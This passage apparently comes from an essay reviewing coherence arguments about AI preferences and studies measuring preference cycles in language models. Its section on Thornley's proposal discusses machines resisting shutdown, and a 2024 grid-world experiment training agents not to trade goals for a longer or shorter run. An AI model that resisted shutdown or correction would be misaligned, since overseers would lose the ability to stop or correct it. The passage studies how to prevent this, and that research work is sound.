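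These pressures can differ when outcomes are dated. An agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days is already coherent, so Grace sees no internal pressure on it to change. But suppose its owner values red balls the same every day and has just refused to pay $13 for one. If the agent then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two together have done worse than they could have. This gives the owner a reason to change the agent that the agent itself doesn't have.

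Grace doesn't claim to know how strong these pressures are. She notes that people have remained incoherent for hundreds of thousands of years, and that the arguments may not apply to a machine with nothing like preferences.

### Outcomes that something selects for

If the pressure comes from whatever designs or selects agents, that source might also determine which outcomes count as different. The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed this in reply to Ngo's 2019 post. He would count two complete histories of the world as the same outcome if no optimising process in our part of the universe is likely to distinguish between them.

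Shah's construction no longer works for every behaviour. Suppose a machine twitches in a random sequence. A designer is unlikely to care which random sequence it follows, and a training process is unlikely to distinguish between them, so a history with this sequence and a history with another belong to the same outcome. A utility function on these outcomes can't give 1 to the first history and 0 to the second.

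Broome and Gustafsson decide whether outcomes differ by asking which preferences rationality allows, so somebody has to judge whether cowardice or politeness is worth caring about. Wei Dai's rule depends on what an agent's trainers reward or correct, which one can find out without judging whether the agent's preferences are reasonable. If a parcel company's delivery robot kept driving round three cities and back, the company would notice the wasted fuel and late parcels and correct it. A company that runs sightseeing tours might reward the same trip.

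This approach can't show that any preference is irrational. Suppose someone insists on having the injection in their left arm first. If the order makes no difference to whatever selects agents, both orders are the same outcome under Wei Dai's rule, but it doesn't follow that the person ought to be indifferent between them. Preference cycles over such differences might also last indefinitely, because nothing would remove them.

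Ngo replied that the argument now relies on which goals people are likely to build into machines, so it depends little on coherence. Wei Dai answered that his version at least gives a reasonable meaning to the claim that sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent. But even if that claim is true, the outcomes these agents have preferences over need not be states. People who want a book to have a reader every year distinguish between histories that end in the same state, and they may build machines that do so too.

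### Caring about results and about how things unfold

In *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, the pseudonymous writer DragonGod doubts that capable machines will maximise one fixed utility function over states, since neither humans nor other animals do. On this view, values are context-dependent influences on decisions, and training strengthens or weakens them. A commenter on the post suggests that such an agent will resolve conflicts it notices between its values, but won't turn itself into a maximiser, because that would go against its existing values.

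Other commenters disagree about where this leads. One expects strongly coherent machines to be the ones that decide humanity's future. Another points out that an agent that would never turn itself into a maximiser might still build one. None of these predictions rests on an experiment, and DragonGod describes the post as low-confidence speculation.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes between caring about future states and caring about how things unfold. Someone might want their house finished by winter and also want to avoid deceiving anyone while building it. Byrnes expects capable machines to have preferences about both. A machine that didn't care about future states would struggle with hard tasks such as inventing a new technology, where it has to keep looking for ways to reach a distant result. But people who pursue distant results also care about how they achieve them,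 and a machine could do the same. For example, its designers might want it to care about humans remaining in control throughout.

This fits Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, which restricts behaviour only if nothing before the last day has value. The more a machine cares about what happens before then, the less we can infer from the theorem about what it will do.

### Preferences only between histories of the same length

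Thornley has proposed giving machines preferences only between histories, or trajectories, of the same length, in the hope that they won't resist being shut down. Suppose a machine collects coins until someone turns it off. It prefers three coins to one if both runs last five minutes, but it has no preference between any five-minute run and any ten-minute run.

Such a machine violates completeness. If it were indifferent between runs of different lengths, it would be indifferent between one coin in five minutes and three coins in ten, and between three coins in ten minutes and three in five. By transitivity, it would then be indifferent between one coin and three coins in five minutes, but it prefers three. So its lack of preference between runs of different lengths must be a gap rather than indifference. Its preferences can still be transitive, because it compares only runs of the same length.

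Thornley hopes the machine will pursue its goal well during whatever time it has, without giving anything up to make that time longer or shorter. Gaps in its preferences are not enough to ensure this, since a machine that lacks a preference between two lengths of time could still choose either for any reason or none. Thornley therefore adds principles for how the machine should choose under uncertainty.

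In 2024, Thornley and colleagues tested a way of training this behaviour in small grid worlds. A simulated agent could collect coins and press a button that delayed its shutdown. It played several rounds in the same grid. The researchers based its reward for each round on the coins it collected, as a share of the most it could have collected in a round of that length, and reduced the reward if it had often chosen that length before. Agents trained this way collected nearly as many coins as they could and varied the length of their rounds, whereas agents trained in the ordinary way nearly always chose the same length.

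The experiment shows that simple agents can learn to behave this way. But an agent indifferent between two lengths might also choose between them at random. Distinguishing indifference from a gap would require making one of the runs slightly worse and seeing whether the agent still varied its choice.

### How transitive language models' choices are

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They asked about each pair repeatedly and presented the options in both orders. The choices of more capable models formed fewer cycles. In the largest models, the probability that three randomly chosen options formed a cycle was below 1%, compared with 25% for random answers.

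The prompt called the options states of the world, and most included no date or past. Strictly speaking, each option is a large set of histories, because an option such as somebody receiving a parrot leaves the model to imagine the rest of the world. The test therefore measured preferences over something close to states, and the low rate of cycles doesn't show how a model would rank whole histories.

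Preferences can also contain a systematic cycle even when the rate of cycles among random triples is low. A simplified self-torturer might prefer the lower of any two settings unless they differ by exactly one, in which case he prefers the higher. His preferences form a cycle among every three consecutive settings, and he could move from 0 to 1,000 one setting at a time. But only 999 of the roughly 167 million possible triples are consecutive, so a random sample would almost certainly miss them all.

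Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value states for what they lead to. They designed 20 simple processes, each with two starting states that could lead to either of two final states. One starting state might have a 70% chance of leading to the good final state, and the other only a 20% chance. The larger the model, the better its preferences fitted a utility function that rewards only the final state. This is some evidence for the kind of preference that Wentworth and Lorell assume. But each process had only two steps, and the experiment didn't test whether the models would give up a better result for a better way of reaching it.

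For dated outcomes, the researchers offered the models a choice between $1,000 now and various amounts one to 60 months later. GPT-4o's answers fitted hyperbolic discounting much better than exponential discounting, and the hyperbolic fit improved with model size. This doesn't show that the models' preferences were intransitive, because every choice included the immediate $1,000. To find a cycle among three dates, the experiment would also have had to compare two delayed rewards with each other. The main analysis also left out models whose answers didn't give a consistent discount curve.

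### Choices with consequences

One criticism of this method is that it records only stated preferences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, each model chose which of two questions to answer, over 900 pairs. In another, it chose between two office tasks, over 720 pairs, and began the one it picked. The options were activities to start at once, so the experiments did not compare rewards at different dates or complete histories.

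More capable models again had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and cycles for the questions. But some models strongly favoured whichever option came first, or whichever came second. A model that always picks the first option will produce cycles about a quarter of the time if the order is random, whatever its preferences among the tasks. Excluding the models with a strong order bias, the correlation was −0.60 for the questions and −0.25 for the office work. The second could easily be due to chance.

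Wang and colleagues prefer the results that include all the models, because choices that form a cycle are incoherent even when the order of the options causes the cycle. That is true if the outcomes are tasks, but if an outcome also includes which option came first, a model that always picks the first option has a simple, transitive ranking. Few people would think an option's position is worth caring about, but Broome's principle requires that kind of judgement, and counting cycles can't replace it.

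### One ranking or several

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) object to Mazeika and colleagues treating a model's inconsistencies as random errors around one ranking. They asked seven models to compare 50 jokes, 50 people in moral dilemmas, 50 cities and 50 isotopes, two at a time and with no dates attached to the options. In the dilemmas, a model had to choose which of two people a runaway car should hit. One model chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete.

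One test of artificial agents' preferences measures how often a model makes each choice. Suppose it picks X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time. If it has a single ranking with independent errors of the usual kind, it should pick X over Z at least as often as it makes either of the other two choices. The models broke this rule more often than such errors could explain, even with the wording and order of the options held fixed.

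Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model's answers come from several rankings, each of them transitive. Pooling the answers can then produce a cycle that no single ranking contains, as it can with people whose rankings vary from one occasion to the next. For the moral dilemmas, their estimates ranged from one effective ranking in Gemma 4 31B to nearly five in DeepSeek-R1 14B.

Several rankings need not mean several sets of values. In the city comparisons, the models had to say which city had the larger population, a question with a correct answer. One model still appeared to have nearly five rankings, which presumably reflect mistaken or conflicting beliefs. In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the method found only one ranking but the choices still broke the rule, so something other than multiple rankings must be causing the inconsistency.

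Two other studies concern a model's judgements on someone else's behalf. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models how much a person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels, and no single utility function could reproduce the answers. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycles in 4.7% of GPT-4o's judgements about which of several long answers was best, and in 15.3% of Gemini 2.5's. Both studies matter to people who use models as advisers or judges, but neither shows what the models themselves prefer, and neither compared histories.

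### Whether next-word predictors must have cycles

Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that better training can't remove the problem. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and then either picks the most probable word or draws one at random according to the probabilities. Goldstein assumes that an ideal model's probabilities reflect what the words mean, so that its answers to different questions come from one consistent set of probabilities. Suppose that it is unsure which of four rankings of the actions A, B and C to express:

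| Ranking, best first | Probability | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | 0.2 | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | 0.2 | A | C | C |
| C, B, A | 0.2 | B | C | C |
| Most probable answer | | A (0.6) | B (0.6) | C (0.6) |

If someone asks the three questions separately and the model always gives the most probable answer, it will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. An agent that gave each action a single score, its expected value, would have no such cycle. Goldstein argues that choosing the most probable answer is a different procedure from choosing the best action.

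The example shows that next-word predictors can have cycles, but not that they must. If any single ranking has a probability above one half, the most probable answer to every question agrees with that ranking, so no cycle appears. Drawing answers at random doesn't always allow a cycle across three different pairs, although Goldstein thinks it makes cycles easier to produce because any two rankings with nonzero probability would be enough. A model unsure only between the rankings A, B, C and B, A, C always ranks C last, so its answers about the three pairs can't form a cycle. If asked to choose between A and B twice, however, it could choose A and then B, and pay for both swaps.

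Goldstein leaves open how often cycles will occur, which depends on how uncertain the model is and how much the rankings disagree. The low rates that Mazeika and colleagues found are therefore compatible with his argument. His example labels actions only by letter, without dates or histories, so a model could also avoid the cycle by treating A as a different outcome each time someone offers it.

Goldstein also accepts that the problem may disappear within a single conversation. There the model receives its earlier answers as part of the text, so after choosing A over B and B over C, it can choose A over C. He compares this with resolute choice, since the early answers settle the later ones. On this view, each conversation might have transitive preferences even though the model that produces them all does not. A dealer who wanted to exploit the model would have to start a new conversation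 for each offer.
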